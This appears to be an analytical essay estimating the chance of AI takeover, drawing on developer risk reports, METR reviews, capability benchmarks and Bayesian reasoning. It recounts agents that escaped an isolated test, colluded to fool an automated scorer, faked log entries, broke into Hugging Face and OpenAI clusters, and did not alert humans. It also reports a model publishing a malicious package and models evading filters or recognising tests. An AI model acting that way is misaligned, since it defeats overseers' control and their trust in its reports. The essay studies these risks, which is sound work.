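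Anthropic has seen misalignment in its current models but considers it too mild to cause a catastrophe. It thinks misalignment across many situations would probably have shown up in training, in tests or in use by its own staff. It is less confident about misalignment in rare situations, because that is easier to miss. Even so, it believes today's models would struggle to carry out everything a catastrophe requires, and it expects to catch a model that tries.

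Nearly all of this depends on the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could reason, plan and act against its developers without their noticing, so its clean record would mean very little. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Its evidence is that the models do badly in tests of hiding their reasoning and actions, and Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. But a model that could hide its abilities could also fail these tests on purpose.

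The claims, taken at face value, would have justified a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating for the same reason, and would have given it even if he had found every claim convincing.

Anthropic rates the danger from automated research separately. That rating stayed at "low", but a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds Anthropic noticeably less confident in it because AI models now score near the top of the company's best tests.

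Two episodes give some idea of how precisely Anthropic's risk ratings can be read. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the detailed section had "very low". METR wanted Anthropic's staff surveys to include an answer closer to "very low", and suggested a probability of "less than 1 percent" within three months. That suggestion was about a model's abilities rather than takeover, but it comes closest to attaching a probability to Anthropic's wording.

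### Outside checks on the developer

Anthropic has an interest in finding its own models safe enough to sell, but METR has checked part of its reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this.

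Most of that evidence came from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 percent. Five people initially chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them individually, four gave the lowest answer and one never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias the result.

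METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. It had done its own evaluation of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use isn't available before a model's release, and may never be available to outsiders if a company keeps the model to itself.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review. The company made no redactions, and METR wants its control over future reviews limited to removing sensitive information. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request a review of the August report, and thinks it should request one next time.

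He also expects any leading company to change its thresholds, or work around them, if a model crosses one but seems harmless. That worry is reasonable, since developers would be deciding while a release waited on the answer. But the August report does not look like a whitewash. Anthropic disclosed that it took 11 months to notice a gap in a safeguard against biological and chemical misuse, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz found the report mildly reassuring overall, partly because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all.

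Because developers assess their own models, their risk ratings are probably somewhat too low. The outside reviews so far give little reason to think the ratings are far enough off to miss a 50 percent risk in the models that METR examined. In an earlier review, METR (2025) also agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

### What the newest models can do

Developers have far more evidence about Ability than about any of the other three things a takeover by the next generation requires. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones, and the strongest models have reached that limit. Even a longer horizon would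 not show how well a model handles tasks that have no clear finish or that other people are trying to obstruct.

Anthropic has run into the same difficulty. It used to take failure on a set of research tasks to mean that a model could not speed up AI research much. Opus 5 beats the best human performance on all but two of these tasks. On one task, it made a program run 449 times faster; Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. It fell short at writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, passing 81 percent of the hardest tests against a threshold of 90 percent. Anthropic still publishes these results but no longer relies on them to decide whether a model is dangerous.

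To judge whether a model can automate research, Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience and on the pace of progress. Under its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. In July it found that neither condition was met. Opus 5 did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones, and it helped much more with engineering than with deciding what to study.

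Anthropic's finding and Christiano's view that the pace of AI progress has recently doubled can both be right if part of the doubling came from money and computing power, or if it happened after July. METR raises a different problem with Anthropic's threshold. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become extremely fast without AI replacing any senior researchers.

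The August report also covers Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz compares it with Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress at the recent rate. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for the older Mythos Preview. Since the older Mythos model beat the newer one, differences of a few points on this test probably mean little, but Model 2's lead is larger than that.

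Models' cyberattack skills have risen much more abruptly than the general index. In the ExploitBench benchmark, a model gets a version of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, along with the fix for a known flaw, and tries to build a working attack. It earns up to 16 points for progress on each of 41 flaws. The averages below come from runs in which the testing software told the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

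| Model | Average points out of 16 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |

Opus 5, the direct successor to Opus 4.8, completed about 50 times as many attacks, although its average score was less than twice as high. An attack works only if every stage does, so the number of completed attacks can rise suddenly once a model can manage the last stages. Anthropic says it didn't train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, which suggests that a dangerous skill can improve this much as a by-product of other training. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5 on simulated networks, and Anthropic concludes from all the tests that the model is stronger than Opus 4.8 but weaker than Mythos 5.

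Results were less impressive in a small experiment in which Anthropic asked models to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. The goal was 30 molecules that would attach to one protein involved in muscle growth and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 failed in both of its attempts. In one it gave up on part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs, and in the other it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Three runs are too few to establish a rate of failure. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are statistically tied on Anthropic's capability index, so the index evidently misses something about the ability to keep a long project on course, which an AI would need to take over the world.

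Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes them as the company's most capable models yet, with better mathematical and scientific reasoning.

### Signs of misalignment

Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic monitored how it behaved when staff used it for real work. In fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, the model tried to get around a safety filter or network restriction or, more rarely, to gain access to a service it was not authorized to use. Mythos 5 did so about as often. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance, malicious actions or attempts to escape oversight. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures.

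Anthropic finds it reassuring that the model broke rules to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. This is good evidence against the model already having a goal of gaining power for itself, but much weaker evidence against Christiano's scenario, in which pursuing high scores is enough to lead to a takeover. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic's threat model focuses on intended harm and gives too little weight to harm that a model causes as a side effect of pursuing something else.

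During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the record to make this evidence even clearer and gave it back to the model, which acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. The incident is evidence that a model may not stop even when it has good reason to think the harm is real. However, the test had assigned the model an offensive task, so it was not choosing its own victims for its own ends.

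Researchers have also built scenarios meant to bring out misalignment. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed leading models in high-stakes simulations, where some of the models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Such experiments show that a model is capable of this behaviour under some conditions, but not how often it would behave that way in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the conditions.

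All these tests become less informative if the model recognises them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and has a test that would expose such a model 90 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8)

or about 2 percent. Now suppose a dangerous model would recognise the test 80 percent of the time and behave well whenever it did. The test would then expose it only 18 percent of the time, and a pass would leave the chance at 17 percent, hardly lower than before.

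Anthropic found elevated signs that Opus 5 recognised when it was being tested, though fewer than with some other recent models. To make tests harder to recognise, Anthropic used real company code and situations from real work sessions, and it thinks recognition is unlikely to have changed its conclusions much. Mowshowitz is less sure. He argues that recognition matters most when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is what the tests are meant to detect, because such a model has the strongest reason to behave well under observation.

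METR had a similar reservation about Opus 4 in 2025. It thought the model could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that would not appear in its written reasoning and might not show up in Anthropic's evaluations. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, but that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

One of Anthropic's claims does apply to future models. According to METR's (2026) review of the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic claims that any model trained under current practices in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. Anyone who accepts this has to put the probability of Misalignment, and therefore of takeover, below 50 percent for the next generation, unless they count dangerous behaviour without coherent goals as Misalignment.

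### Containment and the world outside the computer

A misaligned model also needs an opportunity to act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have unintentionally given their models such opportunities. After the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test that OpenAI had intended to be isolated, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs. In three cases, they had broken into real systems. Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic should be confident that it would notice a rogue model when it had not noticed these cases.

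Three in 141,006 is about one in 47,000. If break-ins happened at that rate in every kind of test, 1,000 runs would have about a 2 percent chance of including one. The true rate surely varies a lot with what the developer asks a model to do. Even so, a pre-release evaluation can easily miss behaviour this rare, which can then appear several times once a company runs the model on a large scale.

Anthropic's main argument for containment is that a catastrophe would take many attempts, and monitoring would catch at least one. Suppose a model has to take 20 covert actions, and monitoring has an independent 10 percent chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. But if the next model hides its actions better and the chance per action falls to 1 percent, the overall chance drops to 18 percent. Containment that works well today could therefore fail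 within one generation if models became much better at acting covertly.

Catching an action helps only if people recognise it as serious. Mowshowitz doubts they would, because the early stages of a dangerous attempt might look like the small violations that companies already tolerate. He is also unconvinced by Anthropic's argument that it could stop a model that had copied itself to outside computers, and he thinks it would be quite bad if Model 2 copied itself this way.

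There is least direct evidence on whether a takeover attempt would succeed. Opus 5 produces only text, so it can affect the physical world only through computers, machines and people. Anthropic tested whether a version without safeguards could run a political influence campaign, and found it well short of what it would need to do so autonomously. The company also judges that Opus 5 cannot replace the few specialists who could develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but as a precaution it treats the model as able to give significant help with known ones.

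AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, replacement chips and repairs, and they would still need all three if they took control. This is a serious obstacle to a quick takeover that leaves no humans in charge of anything. It is less of an obstacle in Christiano's scenario, because the AI systems' human allies would keep the power stations running.

### What to look for before the next release

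If the next generation had a 50 percent chance of taking over, some of the warning signs should be visible in its predecessors and in unreleased models during testing. The table lists the signs for each condition and observations that would count against the estimate.

| Condition | Expected before release if 50 percent were right | Would count against 50 percent | Observed in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
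| Ability | AI runs whole research programmes and clearly more than doubles the pace of progress; models complete projects lasting weeks without help | People still have to choose the research direction and rescue long projects | Anthropic's speed-up was short of a doubling; Opus 5 failed at two 24-hour projects and Mythos 5 completed one |
| Misalignment | Models pursue the same unintended aim across unrelated tasks, and retraining hides it instead of removing it | Better auditing tools keep finding nothing worse than rule-breaking in the service of a task | Opus 5 broke rules in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, to finish the user's task; Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a test |
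| Attempt | Models try to disable monitoring or copy themselves, and developers find out late | Developers monitor every run and stop intrusions quickly | Anthropic found three break-ins only when it searched old records |
| Success | Models obtain money, computers and human help, and keep them when people try to take them back | Operators regain control easily; models still depend on people to keep running | Opus 5 was well below running an influence campaign alone; AI systems could not sustain themselves |

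The observations about Attempt fit a high estimate best, and those about Ability and Success fit it worst. The record on Misalignment is mixed and the hardest to interpret, since a model that was good at deception would leave few signs. A lack of ability is harder to fake for long, because companies want as much useful work from their models as they can get and would probably replace a model that secretly held back on everything with one that didn't.

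The signs could also appear very late. If a company's internal models began to do most of its research, all the signs in the first column might appear in the weeks before a release, or in a system that is never released. For competitive reasons, Anthropic publishes only some of its measurements of how much AI speeds up its research, so outsiders would probably learn of such a change after employees did.

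### From "low" to 50 percent in one generation

Someone can accept Anthropic's rating for today's models and still expect a disaster from later ones. Anthropic warned in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it would have to make faster progress on mitigations to keep the risk low. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that abilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so the risk keeps rising until a disaster happens. He considers the absence of one so far only modest evidence of safety.

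A steady rise in risk would not make the next-generation claim true. Suppose "low" means a 1 percent chance for the present generation. If the risk tripled with every generation, it would be 3 percent for the next one, then 9, 27 and 81 percent, so it would not pass 50 percent until the fourth generation from now. Reaching 50 percent in the next generation would require a fiftyfold increase.

A jump of that size is possible in principle, because a modest improvement in reliability can take a long plan from nearly hopeless to likely to succeed. An example would be a takeover that requires 50 steps, all of which must succeed, each with the same independent chance of success.

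| Chance that each step works | Chance that all 50 work |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 95 percent | 8 percent |
| 98 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 61 percent |

The real chance would differ, because a model might recover from failures and people might respond to the early steps. But the same effect probably explains much of the jump in complete attacks between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It also makes today's low success rates on long projects less reassuring about the next model than they seem.

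The effect changes only the probability of Ability and, if the model gets better at hiding, the probabilities of Attempt and Success. Greater reliability does not by itself make a model misaligned. Even with Soares's very pessimistic answers for the other three conditions, the probability of Ability would have to rise from about one in 80 to about five in eight for the overall estimate to reach 50 percent.

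Recent releases suggest how unusual that would be. Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several ordinary releases. After that step, the biggest recent jump in its models' abilities, Anthropic said the risk was higher than for earlier models but kept its rating of "very low". It later raised the rating to "low" because of doubts about its own reasoning. Anthropic says Model 2 was not a jump on the scale of Mythos Preview.

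Model 2 was more capable than anything Anthropic was selling when the company wrote its August report. By one way of counting, it was already the next generation, and the rating of "low" includes it. Anyone who had given the successor to Mythos 5 a 50 percent chance of taking over would have to say either that Model 2 was too small a step to count as the next generation, or that Anthropic had misjudged a system its staff were using every day.

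## How far one incident should move the estimate: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In the best-known security incident before Anthropic changed its rating, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. Anyone who already had an estimate of the probability of AI takeover then had to decide how much to change it.

### What the agents did

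The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

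OpenAI meant these agents to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used an internal software service to leave a request for help, and others found it. OpenAI later let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

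Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a general method for producing the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. So they began joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This was the main motive for about 60 percent of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour. About 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications closely.

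The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have had full marks without attacking anyone.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. Between three and six considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, but none did. At the height of the attack, more than 90 percent of the agents on the board took part.

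Most of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't detect the activity until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for example, responders traced a security alert to agents that were using an improvised message board during the same test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

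### A takeover attempt in outline, or a failure of isolation

In his introduction to the lectures he published with Christiano, Wiblin summarises Christiano's view that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano and Wiblin treat these as the main escalations that were missing. Much as in Christiano's scenario, agents under pressure to score well tried to control the grading, gained access their task did not require, recruited others and carried on after recognising that they were out of bounds. Christiano told BetaKit and other media in October that such incidents had so far caused "very small-scale harms", but that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might cause irreversible ones.

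The absence of these two elements is less reassuring if a model could easily acquire them. An agent that tampers with a program that is keeping it from a passing score might treat a human grader the same way. Going from that to wanting control of a country would be a much bigger change, and nothing the agents wrote suggests that it had begun.

Security specialists see a more familiar kind of problem. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits as saying that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". Dinaburg won't predict the future, and he grants that alignment looks much harder than his own field. But if the immediate risk is agents touching systems they shouldn't, he thinks better security practices may be a more attainable place to start. Hall adds that existing defences were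 built against human attackers, who have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, expects a large and motivated group of agents to find a way in eventually. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises OpenAI's monitoring and governance. On this view, the remedy is stricter isolation, tighter access control and people who act on alerts.

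In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that the test itself suggested hacking, that OpenAI had turned off safeguards, and that a better test environment might have contained the AI. He finds the attack unsurprising, since AI systems have cheated on tests for years and have recently become very good at hacking. He still calls it misalignment, because people who worry about misalignment had always described it as an AI pursuing its assigned task by means nobody wanted.

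OpenAI's own account partly supports both sides. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and names four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to it: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The technical report calls the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of events. OpenAI has an interest in that combination being rare, but it also published evidence that points the other way, reporting that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task during one of the training runs behind the main model.

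These accounts of what happened are compatible. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, and OpenAI's training helps explain why they tried. People disagree about what the attack implies for later models, and they can use Bayes' rule to state that disagreement in numbers.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

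odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that AI takes over within some stated period, and the evidence is the Hugging Face attack. Suppose the attack was three times as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in one that is not. Someone who started at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, would multiply those odds by three to get 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. To reach 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, they would need a ratio of 9. Someone who started at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, would need a ratio of 99.

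| Estimate before the attack | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 9 | Ratio needed to reach 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.2 percent | 3 percent | 8 percent | 99 |
| 5 percent | 6 percent | 14 percent | 32 percent | 19 |
| 10 percent | 12 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent | 9 |
| 25 percent | 29 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 3 |

A high ratio is hard to reach because no probability can exceed 100 percent. Even if a coming takeover made such an attack certain, a ratio of 9 would require the chance of the attack without a takeover to be no more than about 11 percent, and a ratio of 99 would require no more than about 1 percent. So the argument is mostly about how surprising the attack would be if no takeover were coming. It would not be very surprising, because OpenAI was testing persistent models, skilled at hacking, on tasks that some of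 them could not solve. OpenAI had also failed to close a route to the internet and did not run its usual monitors on the test.

### Which ratio each reading would support

Nobody quoted above gives a likelihood ratio. The figures below are invented, to show what sort of belief each reading would need.

| Reading of the attack | Chance of such an attack if a takeover is coming | Chance if it is not | Ratio | 10 percent becomes |
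|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers begin this way, and little else does | 90 percent | 10 percent | 9 | 50 percent |
| Takeovers begin this way, but so do many lesser failures | 90 percent | 30 percent | 3 | 25 percent |
| It took a rare combination of events | 6 percent | 3 percent | 2 | 18 percent |
| Companies with poor isolation will have such incidents anyway | 60 percent | 50 percent | 1.2 | 12 percent |

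An event can be very unlikely and still be weak evidence, as the row about a rare combination of events shows. Only the ratio matters, so OpenAI's claim that the attack was an outlier does not by itself make the attack more or less alarming.

The ratio is a judgement because nobody has a record of worlds in which AI took over. Its numerator, the chance of the attack if a takeover is coming, depends on how one imagines a takeover beginning. Christiano imagines cheating that escalates, so he would expect to see an attack like this beforehand. Someone who expects the dangerous system to behave perfectly until it is strong enough to win would not expect a clumsy public attack first, so her ratio could even be below 1.

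How far the estimate should move also depends on how the evidence is described. Some AI agents were nearly certain to misbehave in a test whether or not takeover is likely, so that description gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. It was much less certain that hundreds of them would cooperate against a grader and attack an outside company, so that description can move the estimate further. The description should also include the reassuring details, such as how little the agents reasoned about evading people, because leaving them out makes the ratio too high.

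One way to test a ratio is to ask how far a summer without such an attack would have lowered the estimate. If the chance of an attack was 90 percent with a takeover coming and 30 percent without one, the chances of no attack were 10 and 70 percent. That ratio of one seventh would have cut an estimate of 10 percent to 1.6 percent. Few worried people would have agreed in June to lower their estimate that far if no attack came by September. Attack chances of 30 and 10 percent also give a ratio of 3, but a summer without an attack would then have lowered the estimate only from 10 to about 8 percent, which is much easier to believe.

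A ratio of 2 or 3 therefore seems defensible, and would raise an estimate of 10 percent to about 18 to 25 percent. A ratio of 9 does not seem defensible unless someone can explain why the attack would have been so unlikely in a world where AI stays under control.

Christiano gave his figure of about 10 percent for the next year in November, four months after the attack, so the figure already includes its effect. If he thought the attack justified a ratio of 3, his estimate without it would have been about 3.6 percent. Multiplying his current odds by 3 would count the attack twice.

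When new facts about the attack emerge, a revised ratio should likewise replace the old one. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were trying to learn how to fool the scorer. Trying to learn this is closer to Christiano's scenario than stealing answers would be, so the finding might justify multiplying the odds by 3 instead of 2, but not by 2 and then again by 3.

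### What one kind of evidence can and cannot raise

A takeover by the next generation requires Ability, Misalignment, Attempt and Success. The attack is direct evidence that models can hack and cooperate on a large scale, and that their developer may take days to notice. It is weaker evidence about their aims, and almost no evidence about whether they could defeat a government that was trying to stop them.

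If evidence bears on only one condition, the others limit how far it can move the estimate of takeover. Suppose someone gives Misalignment a 25 percent chance, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other three conditions all hold if the models are misaligned. Her estimate of takeover is 10 percent. If the attack has a likelihood ratio of 3 for Misalignment and doesn't affect the others, Misalignment rises to 50 percent and takeover to 20 percent. Even if the attack had proved that the models were misaligned, her estimate would rise only to 40 percent.

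The attack also led to safety measures that could lower the risk. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If such measures cut the risk by a third, someone who had raised their estimate from 10 to 25 percent because of the attack should lower it to about 17 percent.

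### Several incidents, or one incident several times

Likelihood ratios multiply, so two separate incidents with a ratio of 3 each would raise an estimate from 10 percent to 50 percent. But the ratio for the later incident has to be calculated on the assumption that the earlier one happened. If both have the same cause, the later one was likely whether or not AI takes over, so its ratio is close to 1.

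About 95 percent of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one research model, and they read the same messages and urged one another on. Their agreement is good evidence about what that model does in that situation, but it shouldn't be counted as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence about AI in general. OpenAI's agents had also used the same internal service to pass notes and reach the internet without permission in May and June. Some of the agents involved in July had been in training when that was possible, so these episodes look more like stages of one problem than independent failures.

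Three break-ins happened during Anthropic's own tests, which people had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In July the company called them more a failure of operations than of alignment. In September it found a fourth and, as Hall reports, turned its attention to alignment. The faulty set-ups had given the models the opportunity to break in, but Anthropic now said that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to take it.

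The break-ins at Anthropic share a cause, which is that the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. Once someone knows this, a second break-in is less surprising whether or not a takeover is coming. If its probability is then 60 percent if a takeover is coming and 50 percent if not, its likelihood ratio is 1.2. Multiplying this by a ratio of 3 for the first break-in gives 3.6, which raises an estimate of 10 percent to 29 percent. Two independent break-ins, each with a ratio of 3, would raise it to 50 percent.

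Comparing the two companies is more informative. Anthropic trained different models and its tests went wrong in a different way, so its cases make it less likely that the trouble came from something peculiar to OpenAI. The timing of the disclosures adds nothing, because Anthropic found its first three cases by searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. The disclosures cluster in July partly because people started looking then.

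The two companies share a general approach to training, which rewards models for completing tasks. The evidence is still useful despite this common cause, because whether this kind of training produces dangerous systems is part of what people are trying to find out. If one contractor had set up tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta and made the same mistake each time, however, break-ins by all three companies' models would mostly be evidence about the contractor. Break-ins would count for much more if each company had designed and run its own tests.

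Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said other incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Separate incidents can still have the same cause, so counting them separately also requires knowing which models were involved, how OpenAI trained them and who set up the tests.

### What the logs could settle

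If the attack was mainly a failure of isolation, the behaviour should depend heavily on the circumstances, and some evidence suggests it does. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. It also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it improved them with the benefit of hindsight.

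The agents' reaction to losing access fits this reading too. When Hugging Face shut them out, some of those still running waited or told the others that the route no longer worked. An agent that saw people as opponents would have had reason to look for a way back in. But most of the agents that had organised the attack were no longer running, so this is weak evidence.

Some of the agents' behaviour went beyond their own tasks, which supports Christiano's reading. Agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some risked failing so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent that was running low on its budget passed its research to another with the same task and much more time left. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate what caused this, but OpenAI trains its models to cooperate in some settings, which may explain much of it. A habit of helping other agents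 is less alarming than a lasting goal of gaining power, but it could still make a takeover easier, because a single agent with that goal might find many helpers.

The most important evidence is about concealment. At least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that wrote about altering records wanted to fool the automated scorer. Reasoning about how to evade humans was rare and weak. This supports Christiano's observation that the agents did not treat people as obstacles, and it is the best reason in the logs for keeping the ratio low.

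But the techniques changed the records that people would read, and subtler fakes would have been harder to find. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 records, most of them very long. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

The study period ended on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents worked their way into OpenAI's research systems. What they wrote during that time could be especially useful evidence, because they were attacking the company that ran them and could have shut them down. If they reasoned about avoiding a shutdown, or about keeping access after their tasks had ended, that would favour Christiano's reading. If they were still only looking for the scorer, that would favour the security specialists' reading.

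Logs cannot show what the agents would have done in a different situation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants independent investigations to answer, including whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of the August investigation.

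Researchers could test the first by putting similar agents in a sealed copy of the environment, with a human reviewer instead of a program between them and a passing score. If the agents often deceived the reviewer or tried to get around her, a ratio well above 3 would be easier to defend. If they stopped when she told them to, the ratio would be closer to 1. OpenAI would have to give access to the research model or a closely related one. When the outside investigators were there, OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use the model.

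## The argument that such probabilities are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They made the case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In September 2026 they republished the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with "(still)" added to the title and a preface in which they call the newer estimates "no more rigorous" than the old ones.

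Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments limiting what people may do because of a number that no validated method produced. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they do not object to forecasting as research. Narayanan himself advises FRI's monthly expert panel. A government that restricts open AI models, which anyone can download and run, burdens the people who would have used them. It owes those people an explanation of the number, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give one. They write about existential risk, but their argument also applies to AI takeover, because that has no precedent either.

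### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can point to past cases, derive the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. The estimate depends on which other drivers they compare her with, but that choice might change it by only 20 percent or so, which is good enough for setting a premium. Comparable cases are harder to find for political events, but Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, argues that even a Greek exit from the euro could be compared with failed negotiations or with countries leaving other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree and consider extinction through AI far more unusual than Tetlock's hardest cases. People have suggested comparing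 it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these bears on whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Data on AI itself doesn't supply the missing evidence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe only today's technology.

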